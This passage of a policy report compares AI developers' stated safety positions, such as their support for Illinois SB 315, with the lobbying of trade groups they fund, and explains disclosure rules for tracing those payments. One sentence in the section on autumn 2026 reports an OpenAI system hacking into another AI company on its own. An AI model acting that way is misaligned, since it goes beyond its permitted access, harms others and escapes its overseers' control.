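# Gaps between AI developers' public safety positions and those of the trade groups they fund

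## What is being compared, and between whom

Companies that build advanced AI models take public positions on AI safety laws. They also pay dues to trade associations, which lobby for a whole industry, and some fund think tanks and political groups. The positions of these groups do not always match the companies' own. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors to check that they follow it. TechNet, a lobbying network of technology executives, objected to the audits at a committee hearing on May 20, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. TechNet has welcomed both companies as members in separate press releases.

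A gap is a difference between a developer's public position on a measure, stated in its own name, and that of a group it funds. "Developer" covers companies that build advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. A funded group is any association, coalition, think tank, advocacy nonprofit or political committee that receives money from a developer. Sometimes the money comes from a developer's executives or investors instead, which is a looser link. To record a gap, an analyst has to identify the developer, the group, the measure and the date.

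Requiring a funding link rules out many apparent gaps. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter dated June 5, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked the governor of Illinois to veto the bill outright, which went further than TechNet had. But OpenAI and Anthropic are not among CCIA's confirmed members, so the letter creates no gap for either of them. It might create one for Google and Amazon, which both have people on CCIA's board.

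The developer's and the trade group's positions must concern the same version of the same measure. Anthropic had concerns about an earlier draft of SB 315, as did Senate Republicans and others. Legislators responded with amendments that clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Comparing Anthropic's praise for the final bill with a trade group's complaint about an early draft would exaggerate the gap between them. This problem mostly doesn't affect TechNet's complaint, since the Daily Herald still described the audits as a point of contention when the House passed the bill 110 to 0.

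Membership dates matter because companies join and leave trade groups. Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) in September 2026, so positions ITI takes after that don't count as a gap for Anthropic. TechNet press releases show that OpenAI and Anthropic joined, but an analyst would still want proof that both were paying dues in May 2026.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI asked people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly, and wrote that no outside political group speaks for it. The statement concerns campaign groups, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would extend it to trade associations. A gap shows that a company and a group it pays disagree in public, but not which position the company privately prefers. Paying dues is also something a company does, however, so it may count as evidence of the company's views.

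### Four kinds of gap

The plainest kind of gap is open contradiction, where the developer supports a measure and the group opposes it, or the reverse. For example, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that ITI urged Congress to drop three bills on chip exports that Anthropic supported. TechNet's objection to Illinois' SB 315 is milder, because its representative criticized the audit requirement rather than the whole bill. Still, the audits are most of what SB 315 adds to the California and New York laws that legislators modeled it on, so without them the bill would be close to those existing laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind for large developers.

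A gap can also arise when a developer stays silent while its trade association opposes a bill. This is harder to document because the evidence is the lack of a public position. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, three technology associations that Google pays, all opposed SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. The Daily Herald reported the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic when the bill passed but gave none for Google. Google may therefore be an example of this kind of gap, but it may instead have filed a position that no reporter picked up, or had no settled view.

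In another kind of gap, the developer and the association both endorse sensible AI rules, so their positions don't contradict each other on paper, but the association opposes every bill that would create such rules. CCIA's Illinois letter partly fits this pattern. The association wrote that it supports "thoughtful and workable approaches to artificial intelligence governance." It then argued that no credible system of AI auditors exists, and that Illinois should study the question before requiring audits, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. Its source for Connecticut was the enacted text of that state's SB 5. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA had asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5 one month before the letter.

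The two letters do not strictly contradict each other. SB 5 is a broad law, and CCIA commended only its approach to audits. Two veto requests also do not show opposition to "every bill." To settle the matter, we would need to know whether CCIA has supported any bill that places a binding safety duty on developers. The Virginia provision it praised does not count, because that provision only directs a state department to study whether independent verification is feasible. NetChoice took a more flexible position. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, asked the governor on NetChoice's behalf to veto the bill or, failing that, to strike only Section 10(d).

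The last kind is a difference in effort, where the developer and the group say the same thing but the money goes to only one part of it. Suppose both endorse a federal safety law that would also override state laws, and the association then spends its year lobbying for the override. Comparing their statements would not reveal this. A company's statement takes almost no effort, while an association can assign staff to pursue its preferences. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership*, for example, offers companies a 50-state advocacy program, federal lobbyists and people who track bills. Spending totals do not help much either. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million, but a total like that combines lobbying for and against safety rules.

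### Who the funded groups are and what they may do

US tax and election law sorts these groups into a few legal forms, which determine what they may do with a developer's money.

Trade associations usually fall under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues. Member companies fund them through dues. An association may lobby without limit on matters that affect its members' line of business, and it may take some part in elections if that is not its main activity. Companies can generally deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the share spent on lobbying. The AI Alliance, whose association campaigns for open-source AI, explains this on its membership page and lists what each tier of dues buys. Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee, gold members get a vote for the committee, and silver members get neither. Two companies in the same association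 may therefore have quite different influence over what it lobbies for.

An advocacy nonprofit under section 501(c)(4), the category for "social welfare" organizations, may also lobby without limit and campaign in elections, as long as campaigning is not its primary purpose. Companies, foundations and individuals can fund these nonprofits, which generally do not have to publish their donors' names. This makes their funding the hardest to trace among these types of organization.

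Think tanks are mostly charities under section 501(c)(3). Donors can deduct their gifts, but the law forbids the organization to support or oppose candidates and allows lobbying only as a minor part of its work. It can still do research, hold briefings and give most kinds of policy testimony. Publishing donors' names is also voluntary here, and some think tanks do it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology think tank, publishes *Our Supporters*, a list of everyone who gave it more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, with one entry given as "Anonymous." The list includes Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It also includes ITI, so a company's association dues can reach a think tank indirectly.

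A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. Companies and individuals can both fund one. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor may be a nonprofit that keeps its own funders private. Organizers often combine different types of organization. The AI Alliance runs a 501(c)(3) community alongside its 501(c)(6) association, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* describes Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman supports, as affiliated with a nonprofit that comments on policy.

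### The main bodies and their members

The most useful single record is Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*. The 2025 edition lists the more than 200 groups that receive the most substantial contributions from the company's US policy team. The list also includes universities and charities, so a group's presence on it shows that Google paid the group but does not necessarily mean that Google is a member.

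Evidence for the other developers is patchier. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* includes representatives of Google and Amazon, and TechNet's executive council includes the policy chiefs of both companies. Cleland (2026) gave a federal court a list of NetChoice members in *Cleland Declaration*, which was posted online in March 2026 but is older than that. Other evidence comes from news reports, including Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) on the Chamber of Progress and Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) on ITI. Flynn (2026) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* that ITI represents 80 companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists all six of its members.

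| Body | Field | Developers confirmed | Record and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Technology companies | Google, OpenAI, Amazon; Anthropic until September 2026 | Axios, September 2026; Reuters, March 2026 |
| CCIA | Communications and technology firms | Google, Amazon | CCIA board page, July 2026 |
| TechNet | Technology executives | Google, Amazon; OpenAI and Anthropic announced on joining | TechNet council page, June 2026; press releases undated |
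| NetChoice | Online businesses | Google, Amazon, Meta | Cleland, posted March 2026; Google, 2025 |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies | Google, Amazon | Bloomberg Government, August 2025 |
| SIIA (Software & Information Industry Association) | Software and information companies | Google | Google, 2025 |
| BSA (The Software Alliance) | Business software | None | Absent from Google's 2025 list |
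| Tech:NYC | New York technology companies | Google | Google, 2025 |
| AI Alliance | Open-source AI | Meta, IBM | AI Alliance, July 2026 |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Business in general | Google | Google, 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety practice among developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 |

Google appears often partly because it publishes a list. Microsoft appears only in the Frontier Model Forum, more likely because the evidence is incomplete than because Microsoft stays out of trade associations. The AI Alliance displays Meta and IBM among "200+ member organizations," which may refer to its wider community rather than the companies that pay dues to the association.

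Some developer money also goes to groups that favor regulation. Google's list includes Public Knowledge, a consumer group, which in September 2026 joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. The same definition of a gap applies to Google's payment to Public Knowledge and its dues to CCIA.

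The Frontier Model Forum has a different purpose from the other groups. It is an industry nonprofit that uses its members' technical expertise to advance the safe development of the most capable models, and it seeks to admit only firms that can build or deploy such models at scale and have a proven commitment to safety. TechNet lobbies for its members. A company can belong to both, and so fund one group to improve safety practice while the other contests safety laws. Membership in the Forum is decent evidence that a company takes part in technical safety work, but weak evidence of its position on a bill.

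### Preemption

Many of the disputes between developers, associations and safety groups are about preemption, in which a federal law blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. A call for "federal regulation" can mean very different things depending on what happens to state laws. A bare moratorium stops states from regulating without setting federal rules in place of their laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium of this kind from a budget bill. A federal standard with full preemption sets rules and bars states from demanding more. Under "floor preemption", the federal rules are a minimum, and stricter state laws remain in force.

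If Congress required developers to report safety incidents but not to hire auditors, full preemption of state frontier safety law would eliminate Illinois's audit requirement, while a federal floor would leave it in place.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers only developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released a summary in which this clause instead sets a federal minimum that states could exceed. Broadband Breakfast noted ten days later that the full text had not yet been released.

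CCIA wants a single national standard. Its economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. A federal minimum standard would give CCIA little of what it wants, because states could still add requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers asked the Senate to let states do that.

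OpenAI's support for preemption is conditional. In its June 3 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed SB 315 and similar laws in California and New York, and said it would support preemption of state laws on the same risks "with a comprehensive federal framework in place." An association that wants the states blocked first and a framework later does not agree with OpenAI, even if both say they support preemption.

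### The calls for regulation in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several AI developers asked for more government oversight of their industry. The Associated Press report *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) named Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk among them, and described President Trump as leading the opposition. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy." *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) also included Microsoft among the companies raising alarms. The calls followed a summer of incidents, including one in which an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own.

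A general call for oversight names no measure, so it is not enough on its own to show a gap between a developer and its trade group. It still matters to the comparison, because a developer that asks for regulation while its dues fund a campaign against particular regulations should explain why. Developers have also disagreed with one another over specific proposals. Anthropic split from other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). In October, a federal bill that Anthropic had written leaked, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

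## Why a company pays for a group that contradicts it

TechNet objected to the Illinois audits that OpenAI and Anthropic supported, although both companies had joined it. Such a mismatch can be innocent. The company may value the association for other reasons, or may have argued for the bill internally and lost. It can also be deliberate, if the company wants a bill weakened without being publicly linked to the effort. The table lists the main explanations and the evidence an analyst could look for. More than one explanation may apply to the same membership.

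| Explanation | What an analyst would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Other benefits: the company wants services, contacts or help on other issues | The company disagrees openly but stays, and uses the association on unrelated matters | Non-members get the same help, or the company leads the association's work on the disputed issue |
| Compromise among members | The association's position falls between those of its members, and it goes vague or quiet when they split | A hard line that no member defends in public |
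| Control or veto by other members | The position follows the board or the biggest payers | The dissenting company has a senior seat, and no other member is more opposed |
| Staff discretion: employees set the line by habit or conviction | The same stance on almost every bill, with little consultation | Members voted on the position |
| Influence from within: the company stays to moderate the group | The position softens after the company joins or objects | Years of membership without any change |
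| Shelter: the company moves unpopular lobbying into the group | Silence on unpopular positions, publicity for popular ones, and wider gaps at companies with more to fear from the public | The company criticizes the association publicly on the issue |

### Benefits that have nothing to do with the bill

The economist Mancur Olson argued that companies have little reason to pay for lobbying, because a favorable law helps every firm in the industry and each would rather let the others pay. The problem is less severe where one or a few members are very large. In his "by-product" theory, associations attract members with other benefits, such as insurance or consulting, and lobby as a by-product. The political scientist Terry Moe amended this theory, arguing that some members join because they believe their own contribution makes a difference to policy, and that an association has to represent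 them well to keep them.

Toenshoff (2026), in *Collective irresponsibility* (*Business and Politics*), expects associations to include some members that join for services and others that join for political reasons. Small firms benefit most from the services and tend to trust the association on politics. Large firms are more likely to join for political reasons and to take part in internal policy debates. The major AI developers are large, so they probably do not pay dues only for services such as conferences. But political reasons include much more than safety law. A developer might join for help with taxes, immigration or government contracts and tolerate the association's position on safety.

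Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon shows how valuable trade groups' help can be. The company had pushed for limits on military use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. On March 4, CCIA, BSA, SIIA and TechNet protested in a letter to the White House. ITI sent its own letter, which did not name Anthropic, according to Reuters. TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI then filed joint briefs supporting Anthropic in two courts between March 13 and June 16.

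CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026), filed on March 13, argued that the government had skipped the procedures Congress requires for excluding a supplier, and raised concerns about Anthropic's free speech rights. It expressly declined "to opine on the merits of any particular AI safety restriction." TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, stressed the harm to other members, many of which use Anthropic's model Claude in products they sell to the government. The associations could therefore defend Anthropic, and Anthropic could welcome their help, despite disagreeing about military AI and safety law.

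The briefs fit Olson's theory poorly in one respect, because a side-payment keeps members only if outsiders cannot get it, and CCIA signed every brief even though Anthropic is not among its confirmed members. The briefs also did not keep Anthropic in ITI. Less than three months after the June brief, Axios reported that Anthropic had left over the chip export bills. Its departure looks more like Moe's account, in which a politically motivated member leaves when the association works against it on an issue it cares about.

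### Who decides what the association wants

After interviewing association representatives, Toenshoff came to treat an association's position as, in most cases, an average of its members' preferences, weighted by the time and effort each member puts into influencing it. A developer's position can therefore differ from its association's without anyone hiding anything. Suppose that, on a scale from −2 (strongly opposed) to +2 (strongly in favor), a developer supports an audit rule at +2 and supplies a tenth of the effort, while the other members average −1. The association's position is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7, so it opposes the rule. The developer would have to supply a third of all the effort to make the association neutral.

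A company may not think it worthwhile to try to soften its trade association's position. Outsiders cannot see what happens inside an association, so the company gets no public credit for doing this, whereas it gets credit immediately for endorsing a bill in its own name. Toenshoff therefore expects some companies with popular views to speak for themselves and leave the association to members on the other side. If both sides push hard, the association may be unable to take a strong position.

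Formal rules matter too. Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026), in *Who Governs the Business Association?*, asked the US tax authority for the founding documents of 328 randomly chosen business associations and received 112. About three quarters of these had recognizably democratic voting rules, and only 10% gave more votes to members that paid more or had more resources. In 6%, members outside the board had no vote. The missing documents are probably not missing at random, so these shares are only a rough guide to associations in general.

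Trade association members differ more in their dues and board seats than in their votes. Of the 1,013 associations with usable data on dues, 87% charged members different amounts. Companies represented on an association's board had about eight and a half times the assets of others in their industry and were 25 percentage points more likely to lobby on their own. When a company that lobbies joined a board, the association became more likely to lobby too, mainly when the company was large and board turnover was low. Egerod and colleagues measured only whether the association lobbied at all, so their result does not show that a large member can turn it against a particular bill.

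Boards can also act before the membership has agreed. In 1962, the board of the US Chamber of Commerce passed an emergency resolution that let its representatives testify for President Kennedy's trade bill. Under the Chamber's rules, the resolution would lapse at the next annual meeting unless members ratified it. State legislatures often move quickly, so an association could easily register its opposition to an AI bill before most of its members have read it.

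A company can therefore plausibly say it was outvoted, but this defense is weaker for companies with a board seat, such as Google and Amazon at CCIA. One seat is not a majority, but a company that holds one has had a chance to object, and an analyst can reasonably ask whether it did.

### Lobbying that no single company has to own

Toenshoff's own explanation is that companies want to protect their reputations. Consumers, investors and employees may punish a company for opposing a popular rule. If its trade association opposes the rule instead, outsiders cannot tell which members wanted this, and the blame spreads across all of them. The association has little to fear from the public because its income comes from dues, and its members may even value its willingness to take unpopular positions.

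Her opening example comes from the car industry. When the EU began debating stricter "Euro 7" exhaust standards in 2020, Volkswagen lobbied through the European and German carmakers' associations and took no public position on the rules. Bosch, the largest German maker of car parts, answered public consultations and met with policymakers in its own name. Both companies complained about the cost of stricter standards. Volkswagen had more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels, so it did not need an association to lobby for it, and the industry had no serious split that might have pushed Bosch to act alone. But Volkswagen has listed shares and sells cars to the public, while Bosch belongs to a foundation and the Bosch family, and its parts business sells mainly to other companies.

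A year later the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines. Volkswagen had ambitious plans for electric cars by then, and it supported strict carbon targets in its own name. The contrast fits the theory well, but it involves only two companies, one of which had been through a notorious emissions scandal.

For a broader test, Toenshoff used scores from InfluenceMap, a nonprofit that rates the climate lobbying of more than 450 large companies and their associations from 0 to 100. She predicted that when a company and its association both lobby, the company would take the greener position, especially if it sells to the public. She also predicted that companies that sell to the public would be more likely to stay silent when their association takes an unpopular position. The supporting information for *Collective Irresponsibility* counts a company as selling to the public if at least a quarter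 of its revenue comes from retail products, customers can identify it as the producer, and it has no near-monopoly. About 38% of the companies met this definition.

Both predictions held. The gap between a company's own score and its associations' score was about 7 points larger for consumer-facing companies, or about 5 points larger when she compared companies within the same sector. These differences are sizable, since the standard deviation of the scores was around 13. When a company and its association both took a position on a topic, consumer-facing companies were greener than their associations in 72% of cases, compared with 63% for other companies.

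Consumer-facing companies were more likely than others to stay silent when associations took a clearly anti-climate position, but less likely to when associations took a clearly pro-climate one. In the anti-climate case (−1.5 on a scale from −2 to 2), consumer-facing companies stayed silent about 33.5% of the time and other companies 26%. When the association's position was equally pro-climate, the figures were 4% and 10.5%.

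Some of these findings fit compromise as well as shelter. Even companies that sell nothing to the public were usually greener than their associations. That could be because InfluenceMap rates very large companies, while associations also represent smaller members who may find climate rules harder to meet. The extra gap at consumer-facing companies is better evidence of shelter, but those companies may also sincerely want greener policy. Comparing companies within the same sector reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

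Selective silence is the hardest result to explain as compromise, because averaging members' views does not explain why companies go quiet on unpopular positions in particular. Even so, a silent company might privately agree with its association, or might disagree but want to avoid a public fight with it. The data also compare companies and associations only on the same general topic, such as carbon taxes, and not on the same bill. Toenshoff does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

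### What consumers do when they learn about lobbying

Sheltering behind a trade association makes sense for a company only if the public reacts less to the association's lobbying than to the company's own. Toenshoff tested this in a survey experiment with 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy. Everyone read a short text about aviation emissions and two EU proposals, a jet fuel tax and tighter emissions trading. Some then read that one airline had opposed the proposals, that another had supported them, that the association Airlines for Europe had opposed them, or some combination of these. The eight groups included a control group that read nothing about lobbying.

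Respondents then chose between flights on the two airlines. In one choice the prices were equal, and in three others the airline that opposed the rules was cheaper by €4, €8 or €30. The table shows how much each text changed the share choosing the airline that supported the rules, pooled over all four choices.

| What respondents read about | Change from control group (percentage points) |
|---|---|
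| Opposing airline | +28.0 |
| Supporting airline | +28.2 |
| Both airlines | +38.4 |
| Association only | +1.9 (not statistically significant) |
| Association and opposing airline | +20.8 |
| Association and supporting airline | +29.9 |
| Association and both airlines | +36.1 |

The near-zero result for the association is less striking than it looks, because people who read only about the association learned nothing about how the two airlines differed and so had no reason to switch between them. A better test is whether they turned against flying. Respondents also chose between each airline and a slower train at the same price, and some said whether they would fly less in future. In the pooled sample, reading about the association did not significantly change either answer, though it lowered both airlines' attractiveness ratings by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

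The large effects for individual airlines also call for some caution. According to the supporting information for *Collective Irresponsibility*, when prices were equal, reading about the opposing airline's lobbying raised the other airline's share by only 14 points, from 50% to 64%. The effect was 39 points when the opposing airline was €4 cheaper and almost everyone in the control group chose it. Participants also made imaginary bookings minutes after reading about the lobbying, and Toenshoff expects real reactions to be smaller.

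For AI developers, the most relevant row may be the one pairing the association with the supporting airline. That airline gained as much as it did when respondents heard nothing about the association, even though 56% of the people in that group believed the airline was a member. The text they read did not state this or mention dues. Nobody has tested in this setting what happens when readers learn that a company praising a rule also pays the group fighting it, which is the information a gap analysis provides.

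The experiment shows that an association could shelter a company, but not that Volkswagen or any other company joined one for this purpose. A company outvoted by fellow members would get the same protection.

### Evidence from leaked donor lists

Research on secret political giving comes closer to explaining companies' motives. *Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness* (Jia, Markus and Werner, 2023) develops a theory of why law-abiding companies hide political activity. It distinguishes organizational concealment, in which a company works through another body such as a think tank, from informational concealment, in which it manipulates public information to hide its lobbying. Lobbying through an association with a public member list resembles organizational concealment, since outsiders can see who belongs but not what each member asked for. According to Texas McCombs' *What Makes Companies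 Choose Dark Money?*, the theory predicts more concealment when hiding takes few resources, when most of the potential gains or losses fall to one company, and when a lawmaker is hard to win over.

Leaks have let researchers see how investors react when a company's hidden political funding is revealed. Werner (2017), in *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, studied 66 listed companies exposed as donors to a nonprofit linked to the Republican Governors Association. On average, their shares did better than expected, but shares did worse at companies whose shareholders had recently filed a resolution asking for disclosure of political spending.

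*Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity* (Minefee, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) found that investors reacted negatively, on average, to companies that sponsored the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative model bills for state legislators. They reacted more negatively to companies with liberal-leaning employees. Texas McCombs' *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions* reports average losses of 0.06% to 2.66% among 169 companies, depending on the period measured.

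In *Going Dark* (2025), Guedhami, Knill and colleagues added a third leak, from a group that ran attack ads against President Obama. They measured Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value relative to the value of its assets, over the two years before and after each leak. Tobin's Q fell by 14.4% for donors to the attack-ad group and rose by 3.7% for donors to the other two. The effects were stronger where a company's secret giving did not match the political leaning of its open donations. Guedhami and colleagues conclude that companies hide donations partly to avoid exposing such mismatches.

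That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A fall in value after exposure shows that the tie was risky, not that managers hid it for that reason. The results also differed by time period. ALEC's sponsors lost value in the days around the leak, but their Tobin's Q was up 2.8% in the longer comparison. The inconsistency here is also between donations to different political camps, which is quite different from supporting a safety bill while paying dues to a group that opposes it. Investors also seem to treat trade associations differently from secret donations. Texas McCombs reports that Werner advises companies to consider lobbying alone or through trade associations, which people regard as more above board.

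### How far this applies to AI developers

Toenshoff's theory depends on customers who know whose product they are buying and can easily switch. A developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to the public has such customers. One that mostly sells other businesses access to its models is closer to Bosch and has less reason to hide its lobbying from consumers. Customers also have to care about the issue. In the airline experiment, news of the opposing airline's lobbying moved choices by about 11 points among people who worried little about climate change and 32 points among the rest. If most chatbot users have no view on third-party audits, a developer has little to fear from them whether it supports or opposes audits.

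Companies may find it harder to hide these contradictions from employees, who can ask colleagues which associations the company pays and what it told those associations. The ALEC study suggests that investors expect trouble when a company's political ties clash with its employees' views. But a researcher who objects to an association may find that rival developers also belong to it, so, like the airline passenger, they can't avoid it by switching companies. Share-price studies are of limited use for privately held developers, whose investors may already know about their lobbying.

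Governments complicate the theory most, because the position that pleases the public may anger the White House. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) attributed the protests to groups that represent companies including Google and Apple. A member that wanted to help Anthropic without confronting the president could let these groups object instead. Microsoft (2026) filed a brief in its own name on March 10. Lee (2026) reported in *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech* that NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association made no statements on the dispute. Both had applauded Trump's AI framework. Associations can therefore shield companies from a government as well as from consumers, and the position they shield need not be the one against regulation.

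AI safety bills also cover fewer companies than climate rules do. Jia and colleagues' theory would predict more concealment here, because a handful of developers bear most of the costs. But a trade group spreads blame well only when many of its members could plausibly be behind its position. TechNet has more than 100 members, but SB 315 directly binds only a few of them.

Proving intent would require internal records like those that emerged from the tobacco industry. Without them, an analyst can still check whether other members publicly opposed the bill. If an association's position is an average of its members' positions, and one member is more favorable to the bill than the association, at least one other must be less favorable. If the position is an honest compromise, some of those less favorable members should be willing to oppose the bill in their own names. If none does, it is more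 likely that members are using the association as shelter, but also more likely that staff acted alone or that the opponents are small firms nobody asked. For the Illinois audits, the analyst would look for a TechNet member that publicly opposed what OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

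## Finding out which groups a developer funds

No single public record lists all the groups an AI developer pays. Lobbying reports, tax returns and election filings each disclose some of the payments, and companies and associations choose what else to publish. An analyst usually has to combine several of these sources to show that a developer funds a group, and often still cannot learn the amount.

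### Federal lobbying reports

Organizations that lobby the US federal government file three forms under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). The rules in the table come from the US House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025).

| Form | Who files, and when | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD-1 (registration) | Organizations whose own lobbying costs more than $16,000 a quarter, and lobbying firms for each client that pays more than $3,500 a quarter; due within 45 days | The client, its lobbyists and some "affiliated organizations" that help pay for and direct the lobbying | Most dues-paying members of an association |
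| LD-2 (activity) | Every registrant, within 20 days of the end of each quarter | Total spending or income to the nearest $10,000, issues, bill numbers, lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted | Which side the client took, and how the money divides among issues |
| LD-203 (contributions) | Registrants and individual lobbyists, twice a year | Gifts totaling $200 or more to a federal candidate, leadership PAC or party committee, and payments for events honoring officials | Association dues |

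A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying over three months. So a chief executive who occasionally meets senators is not listed by name, but the cost of the trips counts toward the company's lobbying total.

An association's lobbying registration must list its affiliated organizations, which are organizations that pay for its lobbying, but this rule doesn't cover every member that funds it. The association has to name a member only if the member contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter toward its lobbying and also takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. If OpenAI met both conditions for TechNet, it would appear on TechNet's registration, rather than TechNet appearing on OpenAI's.

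The guidance gives examples of how members can stay unnamed. In one, a company pays an association $30,000 a month for lobbying, attends its annual meeting and informally gives it a list of legislative priorities. That does not count as active participation, so $360,000 a year can go unreported. In another, a company sits on the committee that plans the lobbying but can stay unnamed because it pays only $1,000 a month, which is below the money threshold. A board seat counts as active participation in a 20-member association that mainly lobbies, but not in a 1,000-member association whose board only approves the lobbying budget.

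Even a member that meets both conditions may stay off the form if the association's public website lists it as a member or contributor, because the registration can then give the web address instead. This exception does not cover a member that controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part," which under the guidance generally means about 20% control. In practice, analysts often have to return to the association's membership page, and they should save dated copies of it because next year's version may not show who belonged this year.

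A company that files an LD-2 must ask each association it pays what portion of its dues went to lobbying, and include that portion in the total lobbying expenses it reports. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that total came from dues. Adding a developer's total to its association's total would count some of the same money twice.

Totals from different filers may not be comparable either. Many filers may choose between the LDA's definition of lobbying, which excludes state lobbying and grassroots campaigns, and the tax-code definition, which includes them. TechNet's work on Illinois SB 315 would therefore count toward its federal total only under the tax-code definition.

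OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, shows how little a filing can reveal. The company reported $890,000 in expenses and named four lobbyists. Under specific issues it wrote phrases such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright," with no bill numbers. Under the guidance, filers should give bill numbers if they lobbied on a bill, and should describe the specific issues well enough that the public can identify them from the description alone. "Artificial intelligence" hardly meets that standard. But the guidance does not have the force of law, and the congressional officers who collect the forms cannot enforce the Act themselves. Even in a fuller report, the law would not have required OpenAI to say which side it took.

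Spending totals are better for following one company over time. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, reports that OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from just under $1.8 million to nearly $3 million in 2025, and reached $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a jump across AI companies in the third quarter, as the prospect of regulation grew.

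### Tax returns and the lobbying share of dues

Trade associations, advocacy nonprofits and most charities file a public Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service every year. The form covers the organization's revenue, spending and directors, among other things, but does not publicly identify a trade association's members or what each one paid. For example, TechNet's 2019 return shows that it spent slightly more than it took in, according to Siviq's *Technology Network DBA Technet*, but not how much of its revenue came from any one company.

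The form is more useful when the payer is a nonprofit, because nonprofits report their grants to other organizations. Developers are mostly ordinary companies and do not file it. OpenAI is a partial exception because a nonprofit controls the company, but the nonprofit's finances are separate. The OpenAI Foundation reported gross receipts of $691,271 for 2024, less than OpenAI's operating company spent on federal lobbying in the single quarter described above. OpenAI's *Schedule C (Form 990) 2023*, the lobbying section of an earlier return, also covers the nonprofit rather than the company that would normally pay association dues.

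The share of dues that goes to lobbying is not tax-deductible, so associations generally tell members how large it was. Companies do not have to publish the figure, but some do. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24* groups associations by payment band and gives the non-deductible amount for each.

Large dues do not always pay for much lobbying. Microsoft paid the US Chamber of Commerce between $500,000 and $999,999, of which $283,500 was non-deductible, so between 28% and 57% of the payment went to lobbying or similar political work. It paid INCOMPAS, an internet and telecommunications association, at least $100,000, but only $6,200 of that was non-deductible, or about 6% at most. Ranking associations by dues alone would therefore overstate Microsoft's contribution to INCOMPAS's lobbying. Even the non-deductible amount covers every subject an association lobbies on, from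 taxes to immigration, with no separate figure for AI.

### Election filings

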